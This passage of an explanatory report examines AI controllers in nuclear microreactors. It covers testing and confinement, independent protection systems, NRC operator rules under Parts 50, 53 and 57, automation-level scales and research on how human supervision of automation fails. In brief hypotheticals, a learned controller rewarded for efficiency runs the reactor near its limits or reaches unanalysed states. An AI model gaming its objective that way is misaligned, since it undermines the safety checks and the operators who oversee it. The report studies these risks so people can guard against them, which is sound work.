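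A learned controller replaces the formula with a model trained on data or in a simulator to choose valve movements that keep the level steady. It may handle conditions where the formula fails, but an engineer can no longer work out its behaviour from three numbers.

The type of AI also matters. According to Bye, developers can to some extent validate that a machine-learning algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can treat it much like other software. Large language models can hallucinate, so nobody can trust them completely. He considers using them to filter alarms, where operators would still do their own analysis. A small model trained only to move control rods is much more plausible for that job.

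### A learned controller in a chemical plant

Bye gives only one working example, which comes from the chemical industry. At the NRC's Regulatory Information Conference in 2024, in a session on adapting to AI-enabled autonomy, E. van der Bijl presented a machine-learning agent that controlled the level of a tank. Engineers tested the agent because a PID controller could not control the level, and once trained, it "worked perfectly".

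This is encouraging but weak evidence about reactors. Bye doesn't report how long the test lasted, how far the tank's level varied or how often people stepped in. Errors also have different consequences in a tank than in a reactor, and a controller can work perfectly for months before it meets a condition it handles badly.

Bye draws a more useful lesson from it, which he calls confinement. If a controller has few inputs and outputs, engineers can test it for its intended use and have some grounds to trust it. Suppose the tank controller reacts only to the current level and how fast it is changing, each of which can take 100 values. A computer could try all 10,000 combinations in seconds. A controller for the whole microreactor might use 20 readings with 100 values each, which gives 10 to the power of 40 combinations, and no test could cover more than a tiny fraction.

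The mine's owner would therefore have good reason to divide the work among several small controllers, each with a narrow task. But the controllers would affect one another through the reactor. If one slowed the coolant, the coolant would get hotter, and another might lower the power in response. So engineers would have to test the controllers together as well as separately, which would bring back some of the difficulty that confining each one to a narrow task removes.

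### The argument from independent protection

Even a well-tested controller may fail, so the usual approach is to have another system keep the reactor safe when it does. Bye bases this argument on three questions that the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For a confined controller, he thinks testing can address the first two. Backup safety systems address the third by shutting the plant down if the controller fails.

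Bye credits R. Winther with a similar proposal, based on the question of whether a company can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe. In such a design, the claim that the plant is safe would rest on the traditional systems. In 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators likewise suggested using conventional equipment to limit AI in region four of their chart.

In the mine reactor, the protection system would work by fixed rules. If the controller raised the power because of a faulty thermometer, the protection system would detect the rising heat with its own sensors and drop the control rods. The owner would have to show that the protection system works from any state the controller can put the reactor in, that the controller cannot disable it, and that the controller will not trigger it too often. The owner would not also have to prove that the controller is always right.

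The first of these is harder for a learned controller than for a PID controller. Engineers set protection limits by analysing accidents that start from expected conditions. A learned controller might find an unusual combination of rod positions and coolant flow that saves fuel and keeps every reading within its limit, but that nobody analysed. A simple remedy is hardware that accepts only the rod positions and speeds covered by the analysis. This would lose some of the efficiency that was a reason for installing the controller.

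This argument does not apply to AI inside the protection system. Engineers have traditionally secured such systems with diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. The industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment in this role, and to Bye the field does not seem ready for AI there.

### Faults that reach both systems

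A protection system is much less effective if a single fault can both cause a controller error and disable the protection. If the controller made two dangerous errors a year and the two systems failed independently, protection would fail when needed about once in 50,000 years, as in the turbine example with two trips a year. But if one in every 1,000 of those errors came from a fault that also disabled the protection system, this would happen about once in 500 years. Accidents would be about 100 times as frequent, and making the protection system itself more reliable would hardly help.

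Designers can avoid the obvious case, a shared thermometer, by giving each system its own, but a shared assumption is harder to find. Developers might train the controller in a simulator that underestimates fuel temperature, while other engineers use the same simulator to set the protection limit. The controller would then run the reactor too hot, and the limit would be too high to stop it, even if the two systems had separate sensors, computers and suppliers.

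Bye leaves this problem open. He asks when a system counts as confined, what criteria could ensure confinement, and whether there will be unforeseen common-cause failures. He also worries that an AI model used in plant design could leave hidden weaknesses if its assumptions are wrong, and that operators would have to deal with them later.

### Unnecessary shutdowns

A controller can also weaken safety by relying too much on the protection system, because each extra shutdown is another chance for that system to fail, as with the maintenance tool that causes turbine trips. Learned controllers may be prone to this. If developers reward a controller for efficiency, it could learn to run the reactor close to its limits, where a small disturbance causes a trip.

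Unnecessary shutdowns at a remote site would also undermine the reason for installing the controller. The mine would lose power, and someone might have to travel there to check the reactor before restarting it.

A layer between the controller and the protection system would help keep the protection system as a last resort. Fixed limits on how fast the rods can move, for example, would stop many errors before they required a shutdown.

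### Proving how often a controller fails

The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. Bye writes that AI engineers may consider 94 percent correct answers a good result, but that nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million.

He does not specify whether he means one failure per million hours, decisions or demands, and the difference is large. A controller that makes one decision a second makes about 31.5 million a year. At one error per million decisions, it would make more than 30 errors a year, though it could correct many of them a second later.

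Testing alone cannot easily prove such a rate. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million trials, engineers need about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble the conditions the reactor will meet. Simulated trials are easy to run, but they prove little about conditions that the simulator gets wrong.

Independent protection makes the problem much easier, which is the best reason to accept the argument for it. If the protection system fails once in 100,000 demands, and the owner wants protection to fail when needed no more than once in 100,000 years, the controller can cause up to one demand a year. By the same statistics, three years of operation without a demand would give 95 percent confidence that the controller meets this target. Ten identical reactors could supply the evidence in about four months. The owner would still not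 know how likely the AI is to fail in any one decision, but would no longer need that figure.

The calculation assumes that nothing important changes. If the developers retrain the controller, the count arguably starts again. The calculation also assumes independence, so it does not account for shared faults.

Government reactors could be one place to gather such evidence. A rule the NRC finalized in October 2026 lets applicants support a commercial licence application with test data from Department of Energy and Department of War demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. For a learned controller, a new version of the model would be an important difference, even if the reactor were identical.

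### Operators under Part 50

A controller that passed every test would still have to fit rules that assume a human crew. For existing plants, these are mainly in section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, which makes them conditions of every power reactor's operating licence. The text in the eCFR sets out the following:

- Under paragraph (i), a licensee may not let anyone manipulate the controls who is not a licensed operator or senior operator, with one exception set out elsewhere.
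- Under paragraph (j), other equipment that may affect the reactor's power needs the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls.
- Under paragraph (k), a licensed operator must be at the controls at all times during operation.
- Under paragraph (l), senior operators must direct the work of the others.
- Under paragraph (m), a plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site per shift. One senior operator must always be in the control room.

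The crew sizes in paragraph (m) date from July 1983. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* traces them to the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted in 1979. The agency wanted every shift to have enough people to respond to normal and emergency conditions.

Paragraph (i) probably does not ban an AI controller. "Anyone" most naturally refers to people, and the reactor protection system already inserts control rods without a licence. It is unclear from the text whether a trained algorithm should count as equipment, as the protection system does.

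Paragraph (j) could affect more modest systems, such as the pump model at NRC Level 3, which switches cooling from one pump to another. If switching pumps can change the reactor's power, an operator must know about it and consent. One consent to the whole arrangement might be enough. If the operator had to consent each time, a person would be making every decision, and the system would be at NRC Level 2.

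Paragraphs (k) and (m) are a much greater obstacle for the mine reactor because they require people at the site. A senior operator must also be there during recovery from an unplanned shutdown, so people would have to return repeatedly if the controller often tripped the reactor. The owner would need an exemption to leave the site empty.

These paragraphs do not rule out NRC Level 4 altogether. They require people to be present, but the NRC's levels concern whether anyone supervises a particular AI. A plant could have a full crew in the control room and still let one algorithm adjust a valve without supervision.

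### Operators under Part 53

The NRC's newer rules are more flexible. Part 53, an optional alternative for new plants, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. It has two classes of plant, according to the eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*. In "interaction-dependent-mitigation" facilities, people may have to act to limit an accident. "Self-reliant-mitigation" facilities deal with accidents without human action.

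The NRC can class a plant as self-reliant only if it finds that the plant meets the five criteria in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. Four of them require that the safety case not depend on human action, each in a different area: meeting the safety limits, the risk analysis, the division of safety functions between people and equipment, and the extra layers of defence. The fifth requires the plant to rely on safety features that credible human errors cannot disable and that people do not need to operate by hand when equipment fails.

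The mine reactor might qualify if, for example, it cooled itself naturally after a shutdown. An AI controller could be the weak point, because the fifth criterion covers harm that people could do by mistake but does not mention a trained controller that could switch off the same safety features. The plant's risk analysis should include control system failures, so a careful reviewer would probably catch this. It would still be sensible to apply the criterion to the AI as if it were a person, and to ask what its worst possible command would do.

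Self-reliant plants have a new kind of operator, who works under a general licence rather than an individual one. The NRC gives this licence to anyone whose job may involve manipulating the plant's controls, provided they follow the rules in the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*. The company trains and examines them under programmes the NRC has approved, and it reports their names every year. According to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, they must be able to understand plant data, start a shutdown, send out maintenance staff and notify the authorities, among other tasks.

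The regulation limits the general licence to the facilities where the operator is employed. A company with 20 identical microreactors could probably move its operators between them, but an operator could not use the licence at another company's plant without a job there. The law firm Pillsbury describes the licence more broadly. It compares the operator to an airline pilot who qualifies on a type of aircraft, and says the operator could run any plant of the same design.

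Part 53 does not require these operators to be at the plant. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires licensed operators to be able to start a shutdown immediately "from their location", which could be a distant control centre. The applicant must describe which functions are assigned to people and which to automation, and the NRC must approve the staffing plan.

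But somebody must always be responsible. A self-reliant plant needs enough operators to "continually monitor the operations of fueled reactors". An AI running the mine reactor under Part 53 would therefore be at NRC Level 3, because a person would be watching. Part 53 also lets a company depart from its licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it, but a suitably licensed or certified person must approve this first.

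The most interesting provision for AI concerns load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals about demand. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, at least one of the following must be able to immediately refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation: an operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system with stricter limits than the plant's normal ones.

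Suppose the mine starts a large crusher and signals for more power while the reactor is already hot. An AI controller could refuse the demand by itself. The 2023 plan reserves the word "automation" for fixed rules, but Part 53 defines it as any device or system that carries out a function or task, which is broad enough to include a trained algorithm. A company could therefore let the same AI both follow demand and decide when to stop following it, and Part 53 would not treat this differently from a simple programmed limit.

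The separate protection system would be the safer choice for a plant with an AI controller. It would act at stricter limits, before the normal protection system had to, and an AI error would not affect it as long as it was independent of the AI.

### The proposed microreactor rule

The NRC has also proposed Part 57, a rule for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks, which comes closest to NRC Level 4. Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation, and staffing requirements would reflect operators' smaller role. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet.

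The NRC had not settled how to deal with autonomy when it published the proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), on 1 May. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists remote and autonomous operation among the subjects the agency asked specific questions about, with comments due by 15 June.

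Part 57 still appears to be a proposal as of December 2026. It comes under Executive Order 14300. The October rule on test data was the first major reactor rule that the NRC finalised under that order, and there is no sign of a final Part 57 since then. A company applying now could use Part 50 or Part 53, but could not count on the freedoms in the proposal.

The proposal's reasoning could favour AI control. The NRC could analyse only the worst possible accident instead of many. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* reports that the radiation dose from an accident must stay within 1 rem, which it compares to a CT scan. If the dose stays that low whatever the controller does, public safety does not depend on the AI being reliable, and most of the difficulty of proving its failure rate disappears.

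This works only if the worst accident includes the worst that the controller could do. For the mine reactor, engineers would have to assume that the AI pulls out every control rod as fast as the motors allow, and perhaps stops the coolant at the same time. An analysis based on random equipment failures could miss this, because such failures seldom combine so harmfully.

An AI controller is also hard to reconcile with the speed of licensing. The NRC expects to issue construction permits and operating licences in perhaps 6 to 12 months, according to Exchange Monitor (2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified the shorter reviews by calling the designs "very very simple machines". Adding a complex trained controller makes a reactor less simple, which weakens that justification unless the controller cannot affect safety.

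### The case for fewer operators

Companies want these changes largely because of cost. Under the crew sizes in Part 50, a plant with one reactor must fill four licensed posts around the clock. Filling them takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 people working 40 hours each, without counting cover for holidays, sickness and training.

If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $3.4 million whatever the size of the reactor. For a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90 percent of the time, this adds about 43 cents per megawatt-hour. For the 5-megawatt mine reactor, it adds about $86, which could easily make the project uneconomic. If one crew could supervise 20 such reactors remotely, the cost would fall to about $4 per megawatt-hour.

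The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* likewise argues, without giving numbers, that operator requirements meant for large plants can become a main source of cost and complexity at smaller or more autonomous ones. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, but its argument is sound because the crew sizes come from plants that need people to manage accidents. Muhlheim and colleagues also expect that automation and autonomy could "drastically reduce" fixed operation and maintenance costs.

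This argument supports having fewer staff, but only partly supports using AI. Part 53 relaxes the staffing rules for plants that can survive an accident unaided, whatever kind of controller they have. A PID controller might follow the mine's demand well enough. AI would be worth using where fixed rules do badly, as in the chemical tank, or where one crew needs help to monitor 20 reactors at once.

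### Bye's case for keeping people in the loop

Bye concludes that people must oversee and control any AI that a plant uses for safety or for running the reactor, even though he accepts that reactors are becoming safer by design and more automatic. His main reason is that some of the designers' assumptions will always turn out to be wrong. People can sometimes respond to a situation that nobody foresaw.

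He cites the Boeing 737 Max accidents of 2018 and 2019 as an example of trusting technology without taking people into account. In both crashes, flight software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor gave a false reading, and the pilots could not regain control. The software followed fixed rules, so the example shows a danger of automation in general. It also resembles the faulty thermometer at the mine. The crashes support Bye's further point that designers must plan the human role "from day one", because having pilots in the loop was not enough to prevent them. With Idaho National Laboratory, he has worked on a method called Integrated Operations for Nuclear, which sets out the roles of everyone involved early in a design.

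He acknowledges the weakness of his position. As automation grows, operators mostly monitor, and he asks whether they can still step in after a long time without acting. Their skills may fade, and a new generation may never have run a plant by hand. He asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight", since a person who cannot follow the AI's reasons may not know when to overrule it. He suggests, as a "wild idea", that an AI could mix good and bad advice at random to keep operators alert. That would be hard to justify in a control room, where an operator might act on the bad advice.

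Remote supervision of a fleet could ease this problem. If a reactor needs human help once in ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew would expect to help a single reactor only once in 50 years. With 20 reactors, each crew would expect to help one every two and a half years. But if the owner installed a faulty update at all 20 mines, every reactor might need attention in the same hour, which could overload the crew on shift.

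Bye thinks full autonomy might be acceptable where even the worst accident would do little harm, such as for a nuclear battery in a satellite, a plant deep underground in a remote place, or a reactor on the moon. He expects normal industrial plants to still need some human oversight.

Bye's exception is close to the reasoning behind Part 57, which also starts from the worst accident, but the two differ over location. His examples are all far from people, while a construction permit under the proposed rule could cover large areas, "including within population centers". The mine reactor might satisfy both. If the same reactor were under a city office block, the case for allowing it would depend entirely on whether the analysis of its worst accident was right.

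## The NRC's control-room automation scale and tests of human supervision

NRC Levels 2 and 3 both depend on people to catch an AI's errors. Long before its AI plan, the NRC had studied how well people supervise machines as part of human factors engineering, the work of designing equipment to suit the people who use it. Its guide for reviewing control rooms, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), has a five-step scale of automation separate from the levels in the AI plan. The scale appears in the guide's third revision (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020), published almost three years before the plan.

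### Manual, shared, by consent, by exception, autonomous

The guide defines automation about as broadly as Part 53 does, so whether a device contains AI makes no difference to its place on the scale. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, set out the five steps in a research report for the NRC. The last column below gives the nearest NRC Level if the automation is a trained AI that could affect safety:

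| Step | What the automation does | What operators do | Nearest NRC Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | Nothing | Everything | 0 |
| Shared operation | Some functions or tasks | The other functions or tasks | 2 if it only advises, 3 or 4 if it has a task of its own |
| Operation by consent | Acts when operators direct it to | Watch closely, approve actions and may give commands | 2 |
| Operation by exception | Runs essentially by itself, except in specified situations | Approve critical decisions and may intervene | 3 |
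| Autonomous operation | Runs entirely by itself; operators can't normally disable it but may be able to start it | Monitor, and act as a backup if necessary, feasible and permitted | 3 or 4 |

In manual operation, an operator reads the cooling pump's vibration and switches to the standby pump by hand. In shared operation, a model monitors the vibration and the operator switches pumps. In operation by consent, the model proposes the switch and operates the valves in the right order once the operator presses a button. In operation by exception, the model switches pumps on its own but needs the operator's approval before stopping the last healthy one. In autonomous operation, the model can stop that pump without approval too.

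In operation by consent, the person decides and the machine acts, which does not fit the AI plan's levels well. At NRC Level 2 a person decides and acts, and at NRC Level 3 the algorithm does both. Level 2 is closer, because the plan's short descriptions of the levels are about who makes the decisions.

The term "by exception" has two meanings. For O'Hara and Higgins, the machine waits for operators to approve critical decisions. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) uses the term for a system that announces an action and carries it out unless the operator rejects it within a set time, even if the operator is busy with another alarm. Both systems would be at NRC Level 3, but a distracted operator is much more dangerous with the second.

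The top step of the control-room scale is also hard to match to a level in the AI plan. Operators still monitor an autonomous system, which sounds like NRC Level 3, but they may be unable to stop it, and oversight is worth little without the power to intervene. The reactor protection system also fits this top step, since operators can trigger it by hand but normally cannot switch it off, yet it is at the bottom of the AI plan's scale.

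O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues published the fourth and current revision of *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* in January 2026. It still has a table of five automation levels for nuclear plants. They list minor updates to five sections, not including the one on automation, and a new section on fitting displays and controls together. They also edited the whole guide for readability, so a few words may differ, but the five levels most likely mean what they did before.

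### How reviewers use the scale

Unlike the levels in the AI plan, this scale is part of the NRC's reviews. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes explain in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* that reviewers use NUREG-0711 to examine how a company designed its control room and NUREG-0700 to examine the result.

Under NUREG-0711, applicants should assign each function a level of automation and give the technical basis for their choice. Good reasons to automate a function include a very short response time, constant repetition and a need for very precise control. Good reasons to leave it to people include a need for judgement and the risk that operators will lose track of the plant if they aren't involved. A company might automate the switch to a standby pump because the plant needs cooling within seconds, but have an engineer decide whether to postpone an inspection.

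NUREG-0700 has separate guidelines for shared control, operation by consent and operation by exception. This is the closest the NRC has come to matching its review to a system's degree of autonomy. A company that moved its pump model from consent to exception would at least know which guidelines the reviewer would use. But the guidelines cover what operators see and how they control the automation, so a model could meet all of them and still be wrong about the pump's bearings.

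*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026), by two NRC psychologists, describes interim guidance with a graded approach, in which the depth of review depends on a design's safety significance, novelty and implications for human performance. The design's step on the automation scale does not determine the depth of review either.

The NRC's main technical basis for dividing work between people and machines dates from 1983, and its staff now doubt that a two-way division is enough. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025), a literature review from the agency, points out that a reactor's design may take over some safety functions from both people and machines. In large water-cooled reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor heats up, without any action by an operator or a computer.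 Engineered passive cooling is less dependable because a technician could weaken it by leaving a bypass valve closed after maintenance.

### From one ladder to four functions

Both NRC scales resemble one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their ten levels run as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers all the options.
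3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action.
7. It acts and then informs the person.
8. It informs the person only if asked.
9. It informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The fifth level is operation by consent, and the sixth is operation by exception as Choi and Kim use the term. The seventh, eighth and ninth levels differ only in what the person is told afterwards, and neither NRC scale takes this into account. NRC Level 3 requires at least as much reporting as the seventh level provides, because an operator cannot supervise pump switching that nobody reports to the control room.

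According to Choi and Kim, the 1978 scale's main limitation is that it cannot describe a system that analyses information automatically but leaves all actions to people. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level, so a system has four ratings.

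NRC researchers adopted much the same categories, which they call monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. In a study of computerised procedures, also from 2000, they listed 15 functions under these, from checking whether a procedure applies to controlling equipment. Each function could be manual, advisory, shared or automatic. The agency therefore had a way to rate functions separately 23 years before it published a table that rates a whole AI system with one number.

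### What one number leaves out

Three imaginary AI systems for a control room show what that number can hide:

| System | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting | NRC Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm filter | AI | AI | Person | Person | 2 |
| Procedure adviser | Person | Person | AI recommends, person chooses | Person | 2 |
| Valve sequencer | Person | Person | Person | AI | No clear level |

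The alarm filter controls which alarms operators see. Such filters are useful because a disturbance can set off far more alarms than a crew can follow, and NRC researchers were already studying automatic ways to process alarms in 1994. But if a trained filter wrongly hides the vibration alarm as a nuisance, the operator has nothing to review. The same problem arises with condition reports that Constellation's software does not flag.

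With the procedure adviser, the operator has read the instruments and diagnosed the fault before the AI recommends anything, so they have a fair chance of noticing if the recommendation does not suit the fault. Both systems are at NRC Level 2 because a person makes the final decision, but the person is a much better safeguard with the procedure adviser. A reviewer who knew only the level would miss this difference. It is most useful to find out whether the operator has any information that did not pass through the AI.

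The valve sequencer is the opposite case, in which operators diagnose the fault and choose the response, and a trained controller carries it out. The sequencer is hard to place for the same reason as operation by consent.

Choi and Kim tried to keep the advantages of separate ratings in a framework for computerised procedures. They use three dimensions (information, decision support and action), each with four values, which gives 64 combinations. They arrange six of these in order, from a digital copy of a paper procedure to a system that selects and carries out procedures by itself. A designer can work with six levels more easily than with 64 combinations, but the valve sequencer is not among the six. Their framework is more detailed than the NRC's table, but they still assume that information is automated first and action last.

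### Systems that change level

A single number also can't describe adaptive automation, in which the division of work between operators and the system changes during operation. O'Hara and Higgins describe systems that take on more work when operators are busy and less when they are not. The pump model might require an operator's consent to switch pumps on a quiet night but switch them by itself during an emergency. That would put it at NRC Level 2 for most of the year and at NRC Level 3 during the hours when an error could do the most harm.

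O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. Fewer studies examined whether it helped operators notice and recover from failures, but their results also suggested a benefit. Higgins and colleagues then found that the NRC's guidance for reviewing such systems was adequate for monitoring them and detecting their failures, but insufficient for judging the different divisions of work and the conditions that trigger a change between them.

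Choi and Kim would adjust automation in almost the opposite direction. They suggest more of it during long routine operations, when attention fades, and less in emergencies, so that operators keep their authority and stay involved. One approach addresses the risk that a crew will have too much to do, and the other the risk that it will no longer understand the plant. The better choice could depend on how much time the crew has, as with checking an AI's output. Choi and Kim point to SMART, a small Korean reactor that can remove its own heat for 72 hours without help from operators. That would give a crew time to work through a procedure by hand, which it would not have if it had to act within a minute.

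### How supervision fails

The difficulties of supervising automation have been well known since the early 1980s. O'Hara and Higgins list, among others, complacency, loss of skill, an incomplete understanding of what the automation is doing, and the extra work of setting it up and taking over from it. People who no longer control a process also tend to lose track of its current state, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness.

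Two air accidents in their report show different ways this can happen. In 2009, the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 failed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over at once, at high altitude and in turbulence. According to the official investigation, they probably never understood that they had only lost their airspeed readings. All 228 people on board died. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana flight 214 thought the automatic throttle was controlling their speed as they approached San Francisco. It was in a mode that did not control speed, and the aircraft slowed until it struck a seawall.

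The Air France crew knew the automation had stopped but could not understand the situation in time, whereas the Asiana crew did not know they had anything to take over. A model managing pumps could fail in either way, by handing back control in the middle of a disturbance or by staying in standby while the operator believes it is running the pumps.

Trust also affects supervision. Bye distinguishes a system's trustworthiness from the user's trust in it, which may not match. O'Hara and Higgins describe operators who keep using an unreliable system because they trust it too much, and others who switch off a reliable one because they trust it too little.

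Greater reliability can make people less watchful. Suppose a pump model gives a wrong recommendation once in 100 times, and an engineer misses one in ten of those errors. The plant then acts on a wrong recommendation once in 1,000 times. The developers improve the model until it is wrong only once in 1,000 times, but the engineer has grown used to it being right and now misses half of its errors. The plant now acts on a wrong recommendation once in 2,000 times, so a tenfold drop in the model's error rate has only halved the plant's. A company that assumed the engineer would still miss only one error in ten would expect a rate of once in 10,000, and would overestimate the safety of NRC Level 2 by a factor of five.

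### The lumberjack effect

Experiments have tested whether human supervision gets worse as automation increases. In the best-known summary, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. They used the four functions defined in 2000 to rank each system by its degree of automation, which rises when automation takes over a later function or does more within the same one.

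When the automation worked, people performed better with more of it, and their workload tended to fall, though that effect was weaker. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

The harm was most likely to appear when a system went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. NRC Level 2 includes both kinds of help, from a model that reports a worn bearing to one that recommends switching pumps, and a person decides and acts in both cases. Choi and Kim's framework puts the turning point later, when the system first gets the authority to act. If the meta-analysis is right, some of the damage to human supervision may occur before that, while people still take every action themselves.

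### The test in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that these results applied to work as complex as running a reactor. They tested the predictions with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole plant, and did not find the trade-off.

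Experts in a control room might differ from people in a simpler experiment because they have years of training on the plant, several independent instruments for most faults, and colleagues who may notice what they miss. Someone who has just learned a laboratory task may have only the automation to rely on.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the simulation, measures and results did not support so strong a conclusion. They accept that the degree of automation (DOA) had no effect in the study, but not that the study properly tested their model. Three of the four had also worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result, but their objection is reasonable. The lumberjack effect is the claim that more automation helps operators in normal operation but hurts them when it fails. If more automation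 did not help the operators when it was working, they may not have relied on it enough for its failure to hurt them.

A finding of no effect is also hard to interpret when the participants are scarce experts, because the study is likely to be small. Suppose operators miss 10 percent of automation failures with less automation and 20 percent with more, a difference that would matter to a regulator. If researchers stage 20 failures under each condition, about one study in four will, by chance, fail to find more misses with more automation.

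The two sides differ mainly over what counts as good evidence. The meta-analysis covers many experiments, while the simulator study more closely resembles control-room work. The simulator study gives a nuclear regulator good reason not to assume that laboratory results carry over unchanged, but it doesn't justify relying on human supervision at NRC Level 3. Jamieson and Skraaning compared degrees of automation, and operators who miss the same share of failures at every degree might still miss too many.

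### From automation to AI advice

Neither result directly shows how operators will treat advice from a modern trained model. Bye gives a reason to think research on older automation still applies. In his view, AI may not create new kinds of human error compared with other automation, because the errors depend on the person's role in relation to the technology rather than on how engineers built it. An operator who has watched a system work correctly for six months may be equally inattentive whether it runs on fixed rules or a neural network.

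This argument is persuasive for boredom and loss of skill. It is less persuasive for vetting, because companies can train operators to recognise many of the ways a fixed-rule controller fails, but a trained model is less predictable.

Better displays could help. Bye uses a distinction between two kinds of transparency. "Seeing-into" transparency explains how the automation works internally, which he does not expect from AI. "Seeing-through" transparency shows the user the automation's purpose and the reasons for its conclusions, which may be achievable. For the pump model, showing an operator the three readings behind a diagnosis would probably help more than describing the network. The operator could then check the readings on other instruments.

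Researchers are building facilities that could test such ideas. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes one and attributes the need for it to economic pressure for more automation in advanced reactors. At the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, researchers can use Rancor Microworld, a simplified simulator with several reactor units and digital procedures. Researchers can test many more people with a simplified simulator than with a full control-room simulator, but the results would be open to the objection Jamieson and Skraaning raised against the meta-analysis. Running the same AI error in both kinds of simulator would be more informative than another study in only one.

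Serious AI errors may be too rare to reproduce at a realistic rate, even in a full simulator. An operator might see one in five years on the job, but researchers have to stage several in a two-day experiment, and the operators know that something is likely to go wrong. They are probably more alert than they would be on an ordinary night shift, so the share of errors they catch is best treated as an upper estimate.

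Morrow and Hughes Green expect advanced reactors to make the problem worse, with long periods of low engagement followed by sudden peaks of demand. They also distinguish designs in which operators may have to handle an unforeseen event from designs in which they can do little more than shut the reactor down. Both could be at NRC Level 3. With the first type, operators must recognise that something is wrong and work out what to do about it, perhaps after years without practice, while with the second they only have to recognise that something is wrong.

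### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department abandon levels of autonomy altogether. The board considered them unhelpful to design because they focus attention on the computer rather than on how it and its operators work together. A single system also performs many functions at once, and the division of work between computer and operators varies by function and can change during a mission. The board proposed a framework in which designers state who is responsible for each function, how this varies between mission phases and levels of command, and the trade-offs between possible arrangements.

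The advice was for the military and did not bind the NRC, which published its AI levels 11 years later. The alarm filter and the adaptive pump model are examples of what the board meant.

Jamieson and Skraaning make a more basic objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply to David Kaber, who had examined the evidence for such levels and their use in design. They ask why guidance for designers still relies on a model that may not predict much. They doubt that levels are useful at all for designing or operating highly automated systems, and their subtitle suggests "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". If knowing a system's level does not help anyone predict how well its operators will cope with a failure, a designer has little reason to choose one level over another.

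The reply from Wickens and colleagues also offers a limited defence against this objection. If the simulator study was not a proper test, the evidence that levels predict performance still stands, at least for simpler tasks, but the NRC needs predictions about complex ones. The literature offers little else so far. The NRC's own review found that many methods for dividing work since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive. A related paper, *Function Allocation* (2025), aims to find methods that give designers more than descriptions of who does what.

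A better defence of levels is that they can help reviewers even if they don't predict anything. Under NUREG-0711, an applicant has to assign each function to a level and justify the choice, which gives the reviewer an explicit decision to examine. The applicant might write that the pump model will operate by exception because cooling must start within ten seconds. The reviewer can then check whether cooling must start that quickly and ask what the operator will see. This use also answers much of the Defense Science Board's criticism, because the applicant assigns levels to functions and gives reasons.

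The table in the AI plan assigns a single level to each use of AI and does not require a reason for it. The NRC could fix this without a new scale by rating an AI separately for each of the four functions and asking how a person would detect an error in each.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, written with the NRC, surveys designs up to fully autonomous reactors to find where the agency may need new guidance. The NRC published a technical report on autonomous operations on 1 May, according to its list of such reports, *Research Information Letters* (2026). Morrow and Hughes Green say this report defines "autonomy" and "autonomous operations" and considers what guidance reviewers will need. Another report, with recommendations for guidance on dividing functions between people and machines, still had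 no publication date in late August.

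## SAE driving-automation levels compared with the NRC's

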